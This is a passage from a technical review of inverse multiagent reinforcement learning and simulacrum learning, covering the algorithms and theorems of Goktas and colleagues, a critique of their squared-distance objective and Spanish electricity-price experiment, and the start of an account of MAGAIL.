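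$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i\Big[V_i(\pi_i,\pi^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-V_i(\pi^\dagger;\theta)\Big].$$

As in one-step games, the inner problem splits into one search per player. Each search is now an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the other players are a fixed part of the environment.

If each player's reward is linear in known features, as Abbeel and Ng assumed for a single agent, with weights $\theta_i$ and feature expectations $\mu_i(\pi)$, the objective becomes

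$$\sum_i \theta_i\cdot\Big[\mu_i(\pi_i,\pi^\dagger_{-i})-\mu_i(\pi^\dagger)\Big],$$

the weights times the difference in feature totals. In a small game with known transition probabilities, the observer could skip simulation altogether and apply Ng and Russell's linear condition to each player in turn, with the others' policies held fixed. Simulation is for games with too many states for that, or whose dynamics exist only as a computer program.

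With one player, the objective is $\min_\theta\max_\pi\theta\cdot[\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^\dagger)]$. This is the zero-sum game in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). A learner picks a policy to beat the expert by as much as possible, and an opponent picks non-negative weights, summing to one, to make that margin as small as possible. The order of the two choices does not matter if the learner can randomise between policies. Syed and Schapire used the game to find the policy, whereas Goktas and colleagues use it to find the weights. If the value of the game is positive, some mixture of policies beats the expert under every allowed weighting. An apprentice can use that mixture, but no allowed weights explain the expert's behaviour.

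With several players, the deviating policies are no use for imitation. For example, if two drivers are both waiting at a crossing, the best deviation for each is to go, but if both go, they crash.

### One iteration of the algorithm

Algorithm 2 of Goktas and colleagues is gradient descent ascent with estimated gradients. The observer starts with a guess at $\theta$ and a deviating policy for each player, with adjustable parameters $x$. Each iteration has five steps:

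1. For each player, simulate a trajectory in which that player follows its deviating policy and everyone else follows the observed policies.
2. Simulate one more trajectory in which everyone follows the observed policies.
3. Subtract each player's return in the observed trajectory from its return in its own deviating trajectory. The sum of these differences estimates the total regret.
4. Compute the gradients of this estimate with respect to $\theta$ and $x$.
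5. Move $\theta$ a small step downhill and $x$ a larger step uphill, and return each to its allowed set if it has left it.

A game with $n$ players takes $n+1$ trajectories per iteration. The final answer is the average of $\theta$ over all iterations.

With linear rewards, the gradient in $\theta$ is the difference in feature totals between the deviating and observed behavior. Suppose a driver's reward counts progress and near misses, with current weights of 1 and −1. In one pair of simulations, the deviating driver makes 3 more units of progress than the observed driver and has 2 more near misses, so the deviation gains 1 under the current weights. The gradient in the weights is $(3,2)$. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 0.7 and −1.2, under which the same deviation loses 0.3.

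The observer has to be able to run the observed policies, because deviations can lead to states that a recording of them never shows. One way to find out how the other players respond in those states is to take part in the game. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that plays a two-player game with an expert and infers the expert's reward from its responses. The algorithm converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds of adjusting the learner's behaviour. It solves a different problem, though, because the learner can observe its own rewards and computes a joint policy for each guess at the two reward functions.

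Algorithm 2 also needs a differentiable simulator, one that returns rewards and transition probabilities along with their gradients. Only the policy update depends on these gradients, because the observer already has the reward formula. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) uses an estimator called REINFORCE, which multiplies a trajectory's total reward by the gradient of the log-probabilities of the player's actions. REINFORCE works with any simulator, so it could replace the policy gradient in Algorithm 2, but it can be very noisy. For a player with two actions who picks at random 10% of the time, in a game with rewards between −1 and 1 and a 10% chance of ending at each step, the paper's bound on the variance is about 10 million.

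### Why climbing uphill can find the best deviation

A player's return is not concave in its policy, because the policy determines both what the player does in a state and how often it gets there. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example in which a single player chooses at each step whether to be in the left or right state next. The reward is −1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and −2 for switching. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player who starts on the left should switch at once, for a return of −2, compared with −10 for staying there forever.

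Now suppose the player must choose right with the same probability $p$ in both states. Starting from the left, the expected cost is $10+19p-27p^2$. It rises from 10 at $p=0$ to about 13.3 at $p=0.35$, then falls to 2 at $p=1$. A gradient method that starts near $p=0$ gets stuck at $p=0$, even though the best policy, $p=1$, is available.

In the inverse problem, this kind of failure leads to wrong rewards. Suppose an observer sees a player always choose left and tests whether these costs explain that choice. The player's true regret is 8. If the search for a deviation is stuck at $p=0$, it finds no regret, so the observer accepts costs that do not explain the behaviour.

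Gradient domination rules out such traps. A return $F(x)$ is gradient dominated if, for some constant $c$ and every $x$,

$$\max_{x'}F(x')-F(x)\;\le\; c\,\max_{x'}\,\langle\nabla F(x),\,x'-x\rangle.$$

The left side is the distance from the best achievable return. The right side is the largest improvement, as estimated from the gradient, from moving to any allowed point. At a stationary point the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too and the point is optimal. Similarly, a nearly stationary point is nearly optimal. Concave functions satisfy the inequality with $c=1$, and some non-concave functions satisfy it with other constants.

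Bhandari and Russo show that returns have this property if the player can choose its action probabilities separately in each state. If a policy is not optimal, some action in some state would do better even if the player went back to the old policy afterwards. Shifting a little probability to that action raises the return at a rate proportional to how often the player visits the state.

On the right, a player who always chooses left loses 11 in total, but would lose only 9.9 by staying once and then returning to the old policy. The gradient therefore favours staying, provided that some games start on the right. Once the player stays there at least 70% of the time, switching from the left becomes worthwhile too. With a single shared $p$, the player cannot improve this way, because staying more often on the right also means switching more often from the left before that is worthwhile.

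### Which games qualify

Assumption 3 of Goktas and colleagues sets out when the deviators' problem is gradient dominated:

- The sets of states, actions, policy parameters and reward parameters are compact, and both parameter sets are convex.
- Rewards, transition probabilities and policies vary smoothly.
- In each state, the value of acting once and then continuing with the current policy is gradient dominated in the policy parameters.
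- The policy class is closed under improvement: whatever the current policies, it contains one that takes the best next action in every state.

Games with finitely many states and actions qualify if each policy is a table of probabilities. So do some continuous games in which rewards and transitions are suitably concave in each player's own action. Goktas and colleagues also list linear-quadratic games, where the state evolves linearly and costs are quadratic. These meet the third condition but usually fail the first, because their states are unbounded.

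Many policies used in practice are not covered. Softmax policies, which make action probabilities proportional to exponentials of the parameters, typically reach the optimum only as some parameters go to infinity, so a compact parameter set excludes the optimum. Neural networks are not in general closed under improvement. Bhandari and Russo do bound the loss for policy classes that are nearly closed. If the best one-step improvement within the class is always within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one, a stationary point falls short of the optimal return by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ times a coefficient that depends on how well the starting states cover the game. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is $100\epsilon$ times that coefficient.

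A restricted policy class may also leave out the best deviation. If simulated drivers can change speed but not lane, rewards that make the observed speeds optimal will be accepted, even if every driver would gain by changing lane. Goktas and colleagues conclude that restricting the class can only add solutions, which is true if the class includes the observed policies. If it does not, every available deviation may do worse than the observed policies, and the minimisation then favours the rewards under which the deviations fall furthest short, which need not be an inverse equilibrium.

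Assumption 4 requires the difference in reward between any two of a player's actions in the same state to be convex in $\theta$. It is meant to make total regret convex in $\theta$, but it is too weak to do so. If rewards depend only on the state, these differences are all zero and the assumption holds trivially. Total regret, however, also depends on how much more often a player who deviates reaches each state, so it can be non-convex if the state rewards are non-convex. Rewards that are linear in $\theta$ avoid this problem.

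### Ten billion iterations

Theorem 4.1 bounds the running time. To get the total regret down to $\epsilon$, it uses step sizes of order $\epsilon^4$ for the policies and $\epsilon^8$ for the rewards, and requires

$$T \text{ of order } \epsilon^{-10}\,\left\|\frac{\delta^{\pi^\dagger}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty$$

iterations. The second factor is the distribution mismatch coefficient, which compares the states that the equilibrium visits, $\delta^{\pi^\dagger}$, with the states where the game starts, $\mu$.

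The step sizes come from a general theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, who proved that two players in a zero-sum Markov game can find an equilibrium by policy gradients if one learns much faster than the other. Here the deviators must learn faster so that they stay close to their best responses as the rewards slowly change. Because the reward steps are very small, many are needed. Their number is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ divided by the step size $\epsilon^8$, which gives $\epsilon^{-10}$.

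At $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is $10^{10}$ iterations, not counting the mismatch coefficient and other constants. With two players, each iteration takes three trajectories, so a simulator that runs a million trajectories per second would finish in about eight hours. At $\epsilon=0.01$, it would need nearly ten million years. The corresponding bound for one-step games with exact payoffs was 10,000 steps.

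Goktas and colleagues call this polynomial time because the count grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$ rather than exponentially. They measure time in calls to the simulator and treat each call as taking constant time. The hidden constants can be enormous. For zero-sum games, Daskalakis and colleagues give an explicit bound that grows with the 17.5th power of their mismatch coefficient and the 48.5th power of $1/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest chance that the game ends at any step. With $\zeta=0.1$, the second factor alone is over $10^{48}$. They did not try to optimise the exponents and expect smaller ones to be possible. The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of players. For example, five cars with ten possible positions each make 100,000 states.

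These are worst-case bounds, and the problem is probably much easier than they suggest. With linear rewards, exploitability is convex in $\theta$, so if an observer trained every player's best response almost to completion before each reward update, only about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates would be needed, by standard results for convex functions. At $\epsilon=0.1$ that is around 100 updates, each with one reinforcement learning run per player. It is unclear how Algorithm 2 behaves in practice, because the experiments of Goktas and colleagues use their methods for one-step games and for trajectories instead.

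### Where the game starts

The mismatch coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often equilibrium play visits a state to how likely the game is to start there. If a game has 100 equally likely starting states and equilibrium play spends half its discounted time in one of them, the coefficient is 50. If the game always starts in one state and equilibrium play then moves to others, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

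However, this definition uses the wrong policy. The proof relies on a bound from Bhandari and Russo that uses the states visited by an optimal policy, here a deviator's best response. Daskalakis and colleagues also define their coefficient over best responses. Under the wrong candidate rewards, a best response may visit states that the equilibrium never reaches.

The two-state example shows that this can break the guarantee. Suppose the game always starts on the left, the observed player always chooses left, and only the penalty for staying there is unknown, between 0 and 1. The observed player never leaves the starting state, so the coefficient is 1, the best possible value. Any penalty up to 0.2 explains the behaviour.

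If Algorithm 2 starts with a cost of 1 and a deviating policy equal to the observed one, the two simulated trajectories are identical, so the cost estimate does not change. The deviating policy does not change either, because switching to the right appears unprofitable when the player would switch straight back. The player never visits the right, so it cannot learn to stay there. The algorithm remains at a cost of 1 forever, with a true regret of 8. A coefficient based on best responses would be infinite here and would therefore give no guarantee.

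Starting half the simulated games on the right brings that coefficient below 2, but it also requires the observed player's behaviour to be optimal from there. No cost between 0 and 1 now explains that behaviour, because on the right the player loses 2 by switching when it would lose nothing by staying. A Nash equilibrium only has to be optimal from the game's actual starting states, so players can have poor policies for states they never reach. An observer who spreads out the starting states to help the search may therefore rule out the correct rewards.

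### Faster methods

Recent algorithms for min-max problems have much better exponents than $\epsilon^{-10}$, but under stronger conditions. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, considers inner problems that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2\;\ge\; m\,\big(\max_{y'}f(x,y')-f(x,y)\big),$$

for some constant $m>0$. Close to the optimum, the remaining gap is then at most proportional to the square of the gradient, where the gradient domination above only makes it proportional to the gradient itself.

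Under this condition, Ha proves that gradient descent ascent with noisy gradients needs on the order of $\kappa^4/\epsilon^4$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the smoothness constant of $f$ divided by $m$. Tuning the step sizes cannot improve on this if they never increase and keep a fixed ratio to each other. A smoothed variant from 2022, which ties the outer variable to a slowly moving average of its past values, needs about $\kappa^2/\epsilon^4$. Momentum methods reduce the dependence on accuracy to $\epsilon^{-3}$, but their bound includes a factor of up to $\kappa^4$. *Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex Minimax Problems* (2025) also lists the $\epsilon^{-3}$ rate. At $\kappa=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring other constants, gradient descent ascent needs $10^8$ steps, the smoothed variant $10^6$, and momentum methods up to $10^7$.

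None of these rates applies directly to Algorithm 2. Ha's variables can take any value, while action probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. Daskalakis and colleagues also point out that zero-sum Markov games do not satisfy a two-sided version of the inequality. The faster methods' different goal, a small outer gradient, is less of an obstacle, because a small gradient implies nearly minimal regret if regret is convex in $\theta$ and $\Theta$ is bounded.

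Rewarding randomness might bring the two settings closer. Bhandari and Russo show that a penalty on near-deterministic policies gives finite problems a stronger, quadratic form of gradient domination. But players would then be maximising reward plus randomness, so an exact Nash equilibrium of the original game would no longer have zero regret in general.

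## Finding rewards and an equilibrium together from trajectories

To test a deviation, Algorithm 2 has to run the other players' observed policies, which is rarely possible for someone studying a real market. They have a record of what happened, often without the individual decisions, and cannot replay the market to see how other firms would have responded to a different bid. Goktas and colleagues therefore look for a simulacrum, which consists of reward parameters $\theta$ and equilibrium policies $\pi$ that together reproduce the record on average.

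### Simulacra

In a first-order simulacrum, the policies reproduce whole trajectories in expectation, including every state and joint action. In a second-order simulacrum, they need only reproduce some function of the trajectories, such as total demand in each hour. This covers cases where the observer sees only totals or cannot see some players' actions. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues call the problem inverse multiagent apprenticeship learning in the abstract of an earlier version of the work, *Generative Adversarial Inverse Multiagent Learning*.

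The observer knows the game except for $\theta$, can simulate it under any policies, and knows how trajectories produce observations. The players' true policies $\pi^\dagger$, which the observer never sees, form a Nash equilibrium. Let $o$ be an observation from a simulated trajectory under $\pi$, and let $o^\dagger$ be an independent observation from the recorded data. The pair $(\theta,\pi)$ is an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-Nash simulacrum if no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from $\pi$ and the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}\|o-o^\dagger\|^2$ is at most $\delta$.

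In the duopoly from earlier, the price is 12 minus total output. Suppose the observer now sees only the total, which is 6. If both firms have the same unit cost $c$, each produces $(12-c)/3$ in equilibrium. The total is 6 only at $c=3$, so there is one simulacrum, in which each firm produces 3. If the costs may differ, any two non-negative costs that add up to 6 give this total. Costs of 2 and 4, for instance, lead to outputs of 4 and 2.

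### One objective and three updates

Goktas and colleagues combine the two requirements in a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta,\pi}\;\max_{\rho}\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|o-o^\dagger\|^2+\beta\sum_i\Big[V_i(\rho_i,\pi_{-i};\theta)-V_i(\pi;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ contains one deviating policy per player, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. The first term is the distance between simulated and recorded observations. The second term is the exploitability of $\pi$ when $\rho$ is the best possible. The stabiliser previously chose only the rewards, but now it also chooses the policies the players are supposed to follow.

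This makes the problem much harder. When the observed policies were fixed, total regret was linear in $\theta$ if the rewards were linear in $\theta$. Now the regret contains products of reward and policy parameters (in the duopoly, cost times output), and such products are generally not convex.

Algorithm 3 gives the candidate policies parameters $x$ and the deviating policies parameters $y$. In each iteration it simulates one trajectory per player in which that player deviates and the others follow the candidate policies, plus one in which everyone follows them. It then makes three updates:

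1. It moves $\theta$ downhill, towards rewards under which the deviations gain less. The distance term does not contain $\theta$, so the record influences the rewards only through the candidate policies.
2. It moves $x$ downhill on both terms, towards policies that fit the record better and leave less to gain from deviating.
3. It moves $y$ uphill, towards more profitable deviations.

All three use the values from the previous iteration. In the printed sampling line, one player follows its candidate policy and the rest follow their deviating ones, but the objective requires the reverse, as described above.

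For the duopoly with equal costs, take $\alpha=\beta=1$, step sizes of 0.1, and a starting point at which the outputs already fit the record but the cost is wrong:

| Step | $c$ | Each $x_i$ | Each $y_i$ | Slope in $c$ | Slope in each $x_i$ | Slope in each $y_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.74 | 2.66 | 0.16 | 0.26 | −1.06 |
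| 3 | 4.984 | 2.714 | 2.554 | 0.32 | 0.142 | −0.806 |

As in the run of Algorithm 1, the outputs fall first and the cost estimate follows. The estimate starts to move once the deviating outputs fall below the candidate outputs, which happens because the distance term pulls the total of the candidate outputs back towards 6. The estimate is within 0.01 of the true value from step 73 onward.

### The trouble with squared distance

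Theorem 5.1 states that, for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the solutions of this problem are exactly the Nash simulacra. The argument follows the one for Theorem 3.1. Neither term can be negative, and the true rewards and policies supposedly make both zero, so every solution must do the same.

The true rewards and policies do make exploitability zero. They make the distance zero only if the observations involve no chance. Two independent draws from the same random process usually differ, and in general

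$$\mathbb{E}\|o-o^\dagger\|^2=\|\mu_\pi-\mu^\dagger\|^2+\operatorname{Var}(o)+\operatorname{Var}(o^\dagger),$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu^\dagger$ are the average simulated and recorded observations, and Var is the expected squared distance from the average. The learner cannot change the variance of the record, but it can reduce the variance of its own behaviour, and the objective rewards it for doing so.

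Suppose each observation is a single bit that equals 1 with probability 0.7 in the record and with probability $p$ under the learner's policies. The squared distance is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so its expected value is

$$0.3\,p+0.7\,(1-p)=0.7-0.4\,p.$$

The true value, $p=0.7$, gives 0.42, while $p=1$ gives 0.30. For the same reason, someone guessing the tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time should call heads every time. But a learner that does this no longer behaves like the players in the record.

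The exploitability term often can't rule out such answers, because the rewards are adjustable too. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing play the mixed equilibrium, each going with probability 3/14, and the observer records who went. The true policies have an expected squared distance of about 0.67. If both drivers always waited, it would be only 0.43. Under the true payoffs, always waiting has an exploitability of 6, which excludes it unless $\alpha$ is far larger than $\beta$. But the observer doesn't know the payoffs. If $\Theta$ includes payoffs that make waiting the best choice whatever the other driver does, then always waiting is an equilibrium under them. It would also be the best solution, with an objective of $0.43\alpha$, compared with $0.67\alpha$ at the truth.

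So Theorem 5.1 is false as stated for random observations. The proof fails because Goktas and colleagues replace the expected distance between observations with $\|\pi^\dagger-\pi\|^2$, the squared distance between policies, which, unlike the expected distance, is zero at the truth. The substitution would also imply that every solution has exactly the true policies, which is wrong for lossy observations even without randomness, as the firms with costs of 2 and 4 show.

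The bias is harmless when the recorded observations are deterministic, as in the duopoly. The true policies then have a distance of zero, and every solution reproduces the observations exactly. The bias is also harmless if the randomness is outside the players' control and adds the same variance under every policy, because adding a constant to the distance does not change which policies minimize it. It is nearly harmless when the observations are averages over many independent players, since these averages vary little.

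Otherwise, the learner can use a different distance, such as the squared distance between the averages, $\|\mu_\pi-\mu^\dagger\|^2$. For the single bit, this is $(p-0.7)^2$, which is correctly minimized at $p=0.7$. To estimate the squared distance without bias, the learner can simulate two independent observations $o$ and $o'$ and compute $(o-\bar o^\dagger)\cdot(o'-\bar o^\dagger)$, where $\bar o^\dagger$ is the average of the record. This requires one more simulated trajectory per iteration.

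Matching averages does not match everything, though. At the crossing with a traffic light, two drivers who each go half the time at random have the same averages as two drivers who obey the light. The observer could add a third number to each observation, recording whether both went at once. Or they could use the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|o-o^\dagger\|-\mathbb{E}\|o-o'\|-\mathbb{E}\|o^\dagger-o^{\dagger\prime}\|,$$

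where the primes mark second independent draws. It subtracts the spread within each source from the distance between them, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the bit, it equals $2(p-0.7)^2$. Discriminators like GAIL's also compare whole distributions.

### What Algorithm 3 guarantees

Even with a sound distance, the algorithm has to find the minimum. Under the same assumptions as before, gradient domination still makes the search for deviations reliable, but no comparable property holds for the rewards and candidate policies together. Theorem 5.2 therefore guarantees only an approximate stationary point of the objective, which need not be even an approximate simulacrum.

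"Approximately stationary" needs a careful definition here. Let $\varphi(\theta, x)$ be the objective after the best deviations have been chosen. This function can have kinks where the best deviation switches from one policy to another, and near a kink the gradient may stay large however close the minimum is. For example, $|z|$ has its minimum at 0, but its slope is 1 at every $z > 0$, however small.

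The Moreau envelope smooths the kinks out. It gives each point the lowest value within reach, after a charge for moving:

$$\tilde\varphi(z)=\min_w\Big[\varphi(w)+\ell\,\|w-z\|^2\Big].$$

With $\ell=1$, the envelope of $|z|$ near zero is $z^2$, so its slope at 0.01 is only 0.02. The slope is always $2\ell$ times the distance from $z$ to the best $w$. Theorem 5.2 guarantees that this slope is at most $\epsilon$ at the best point the algorithm visits. By a standard result that *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) recalls, a point that is nearly stationary for the envelope lies close to one that is nearly stationary for $\varphi$ itself. (In the formula that Goktas and colleagues print, the first term is $\varphi(z)$, which would leave the function unchanged. *A Stochastic GDA Method With Backtracking For Solving Nonconvex Concave Minimax Problems*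 (2024) has the usual definition, with $w$ in that place.)

The iteration count and step sizes in Theorem 5.2 are of the same order as in Theorem 4.1, so the bound is again ten billion iterations at $\epsilon=0.1$. Theorem 5.2 gives no step size for the candidate policies, but its proof treats the policies and the rewards as one variable, which implies equally small steps for both. The theorem also requires the observation probabilities to vary smoothly with the policies.

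The proof comes from Daskalakis and colleagues' two-part argument for zero-sum games. They first show that the slope of the slow player's envelope becomes small when that player learns much more slowly than the other. They then use gradient domination on the slow player's side to conclude that a point with a small slope is nearly optimal. Only the first part carries over, because the slow side now consists of the rewards and candidate policies. Daskalakis and colleagues also note that about $\epsilon^{-4}$ slow updates would be enough if the fast player always gave an exact best response. For Algorithm 3 at $\epsilon=0.1$, that would mean around 10,000 updates, each with one full reinforcement learning run per player.

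Finding the best of the visited points also takes a lot of computation, because measuring the envelope's slope at each one means solving another optimisation problem. Daskalakis and colleagues bound the expected average slope over all iterations, so picking an iteration at random gives nearly the same guarantee.

At a stationary point of Algorithm 3, both drivers can be doing the opposite of what they did in the record. Suppose the payoffs at the crossing are known, and in the record the first driver always waits and the second always goes. Suppose also that the algorithm starts with candidate policies in which the first driver always goes and the second always waits. These policies are also a Nash equilibrium, so the exploitability is zero, and the squared distance is 2. Take $\alpha=\beta=1$. Per unit of probability, making the first driver go slightly less often reduces the distance by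 1 but raises exploitability by 3, and making the second driver go slightly more often reduces the distance by 1 but raises exploitability by 11. Every small change makes the objective worse, so the algorithm stays where it is.

In this case, the algorithm can escape if $\alpha$ is greater than $3\beta$. When Theorem 5.1 holds, it holds for any positive weights, but the weights can determine where the algorithm ends up.

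### Why a general guarantee is out of reach

Methods for this kind of optimisation normally settle for stationary points. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) points out that finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general even when the inner problem is concave, and *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (2024) describes stationarity as the common surrogate. Finding simulacra is also hard in its own right, which does not follow from the general result because special cases of a hard problem can be easy.

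If the observer already knows a game's payoffs, so that $\Theta$ contains a single point, and every trajectory produces the same observation, then the distance term is zero for all policies. The problem is then to find policies with zero exploitability. A method that could always find a simulacrum could therefore find a Nash equilibrium of any game.

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty is in finding one. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist because a certain path must end at one, but the path may be exponentially long. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Goktas and colleagues say this is why they can't expect the objective to be convex or gradient dominated in the rewards and candidate policies.

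Goktas and colleagues are more optimistic in the abstract of the earlier version, where they write that their approach solves the problem "in polynomial time and number of samples". That is true only if a stationary point counts as a solution. They state in the appendix that they cannot compute a global solution in polynomial time.

The blank observation is an extreme case, and a good record can remove much of the difficulty. If the observer has complete trajectories that visit every state many times, they can estimate each player's policy by counting the player's actions in each state. This gives the equilibrium almost directly, and Algorithm 2 can then search for the rewards. The observer has to search for an equilibrium when the record omits actions or when play never reached the states that a deviation would lead to. Some families of games are also easier, such as the two-player zero-sum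 games that Daskalakis and colleagues studied.

### How many observations it needs

The objective contains an expectation over all the observations that the players might produce. The algorithm has only $\kappa$ recorded ones and averages over those. According to the second half of Theorem 5.2, a number of observations of order

$$\frac{1}{\xi^2}\log\frac1\zeta$$

keeps the difference between the two versions of the objective below $\xi$, with probability $1-\zeta$, at the parameters the algorithm returns. Halving $\xi$ takes four times as much data. Going from 95% to 99.75% confidence takes only twice as much.

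The proof cites Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For quantities between 0 and 1, with $\xi=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.05$, it requires 150 observations. But the inequality applies to a quantity fixed before seeing the data. Algorithm 3 chooses policies that fit the record, so their loss on the record will tend to be lower than their loss on new observations. The theorem also limits how far the loss on the record can exceed the true loss, but a limit on how far it can fall below would be more useful, because overfitting makes it too low.

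The squared distance, which caused the trouble with Theorem 5.1, happens to repair this. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac1\kappa\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\|o-o^\dagger_k\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|o\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[o]\cdot\bar o^\dagger+\frac1\kappa\sum_k\|o^\dagger_k\|^2.$$

The loss depends on the record only through the average of the observations and the average of their squared lengths, and its regret term doesn't use the record at all. If both averages are close to their true values, the loss is accurate for every policy, including one that the algorithm chose using the same record. When each observation is a single bit, the error in the loss is never larger than the error in the recorded frequency, and 185 observations keep that within 0.1 with 95% probability, whatever $p$ the algorithm picks. The theorem's count therefore has the right order as both an upper and a lower bound, with a constant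 that depends on how large the observations can be.

Other distances may lack this property. The observer might then need more observations for policies with more parameters, unless they set some observations aside and use them only to check the final answer.

All of these counts assume independent observations, such as a hundred separate games. A hundred consecutive hours in one market aren't independent, because a cold spell or a power station failure affects many hours in a row.

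### Electricity prices in Spain

Goktas and colleagues tested the approach on hourly electricity prices in Spain. They model the market as a stochastic Fisher market, a version of the Fisher market that continues over time, in which companies resell electricity to consumers. The state consists of the supply of each good and the consumers' budgets. The resellers set one price for electricity today and another for delivery tomorrow, and the consumers decide how much of each to demand. The consumers have linear utilities and treat tomorrow's electricity as a substitute for today's. The policies are neural networks with four layers of 200 nodes.

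The data include prices and total demand but not individual purchases, so the result is a second-order simulacrum. The one-step Fisher market is a zero-sum game between the seller and the buyers. The single reward formula in the appendix suggests that the stochastic version is also zero-sum, which would make its equilibria among the easier ones to compute.

The simulacrum's mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own recent values and forecast errors. This means the simulacrum's typical error was about 29% smaller.

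It is hard to tell which period the two models were predicting. According to the paper, Goktas and colleagues first fitted both models to data from January 2015 to December 2016 and chose their settings using data from 2017 and 2018. They then refitted both to data from January 2015 to December 2018 and measured the errors from January 2018 to December 2020, so 2018 is in both the training data and the test data. The paper also describes the predictions as running up to December 2018, which would leave nothing to predict after the training period. Baselight's *Hourly Energy Demand Generation And Weather*, a copy of the dataset they used, covers only four years, ending in December 2018. A price chart in the paper continues to December 2020, so they may have had later data from another source. If they didn't, every price in the test was also in the training data.

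An overlap would help both models, but it would probably help the network more. An ARIMA model typically has a handful of parameters and cannot memorise much, while networks of the size used here have on the order of 100,000.

Goktas and colleagues also ran the simulacrum with five random seeds and reported the best result. If the errors of different runs are roughly normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical run. The paper doesn't report how widely the runs varied, so we can't tell how much this matters.

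ARIMA is also a weak baseline for this task. A plain ARIMA model uses only past prices, while the simulacrum also had demand data. Forecasters of electricity prices normally use such information. For example, the *Open-access benchmark dataset for day-ahead electricity prices*, which covers five markets outside Spain, supplies two forecasts of price drivers, such as demand and wind generation, with each price series. The paper also doesn't state the forecast horizon, which matters because an ARIMA model without seasonal terms can do well an hour ahead, but over months its forecasts settle into a straight line.

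Mean squared error would not reveal the bias in the distance term either. The best forecast by that measure is the average price, so a simulated market with too little random variation in its prices would score better than one with the right amount. The missing variation might not matter to someone forecasting prices, but it would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know how often prices spike.

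The experiment shows that the method can run on real data with neural network policies, which the theory does not cover, and fit a price series at least as closely as a simple statistical model. That is encouraging for an algorithm whose worst-case bound starts at ten billion iterations. But nobody knows the true utilities of Spanish consumers, so the experiment cannot show that the method recovered them. Goktas and colleagues also do not report the exploitability of the learned policies, which would indicate whether they are close to an equilibrium. It is also unclear whether the game contributed to the accuracy. Training the same networks on the same data with $\beta=0$, so that they only had to fit the observations, would have tested this.

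## Imitating several agents with one discriminator each

Algorithm 3 compares simulated and recorded observations using a fixed distance, and a poor choice of distance biases the result. A discriminator instead learns from the data which differences distinguish them. In 2018, Song and colleagues used discriminators to extend GAIL to games. Their method, multi-agent GAIL (MAGAIL), trains one policy and usually one discriminator for each agent. It needs recorded trajectories and a simulator of the environment, but no reward formula or further access to the experts.

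### From equilibrium conditions to summed regret

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from single-agent inverse reinforcement learning, which compares the expert with an optimal policy. A game has no single optimal policy, so Song and colleagues started from the conditions for a Nash equilibrium, written as a constrained optimisation problem.

The unknowns are the policies $\pi$ and a value $v_i(s)$ for each player and state, which stands for the return that player $i$ can expect from $s$ onwards. A player who takes action $a_i$ once and then collects $v_i$ expects

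$$q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

The problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,v}\;\sum_i\sum_s\Big(v_i(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i}[q_i(s,a_i)]\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(s)\ge q_i(s,a_i)\ \text{ for all } i,s,a_i.$$

The constraints mean that no single action beats the stated value. They keep the objective at or above zero, and it reaches zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. (They also apply in states that play never reaches, so they are slightly stricter than the definition used so far.)

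For any policies $\pi$, the objective is zero when $v$ is the true value of following them, because the value of a state is then the average of $q_i$ over the player's own actions. Only the constraints distinguish equilibria from other policy profiles. To build an inverse problem, Song and colleagues needed a single number measuring how far a profile is from satisfying the constraints. They multiplied each constraint's violation by a non-negative Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and added up the results.

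They first stretched the constraints over several steps. Let $\tau_i$ be a sequence of states and player $i$'s actions, and let $Q_i(\tau_i)$ be the player's expected return if that sequence occurs and the player then goes back to its usual policy. For a profile $\pi^*$, whose value to player $i$ from the starting state is $\hat v_i(s_0)$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi^*,\lambda)=\sum_i\sum_{\tau_i}\lambda(\tau_i)\,\big[Q_i(\tau_i)-\hat v_i(s_0)\big].$$

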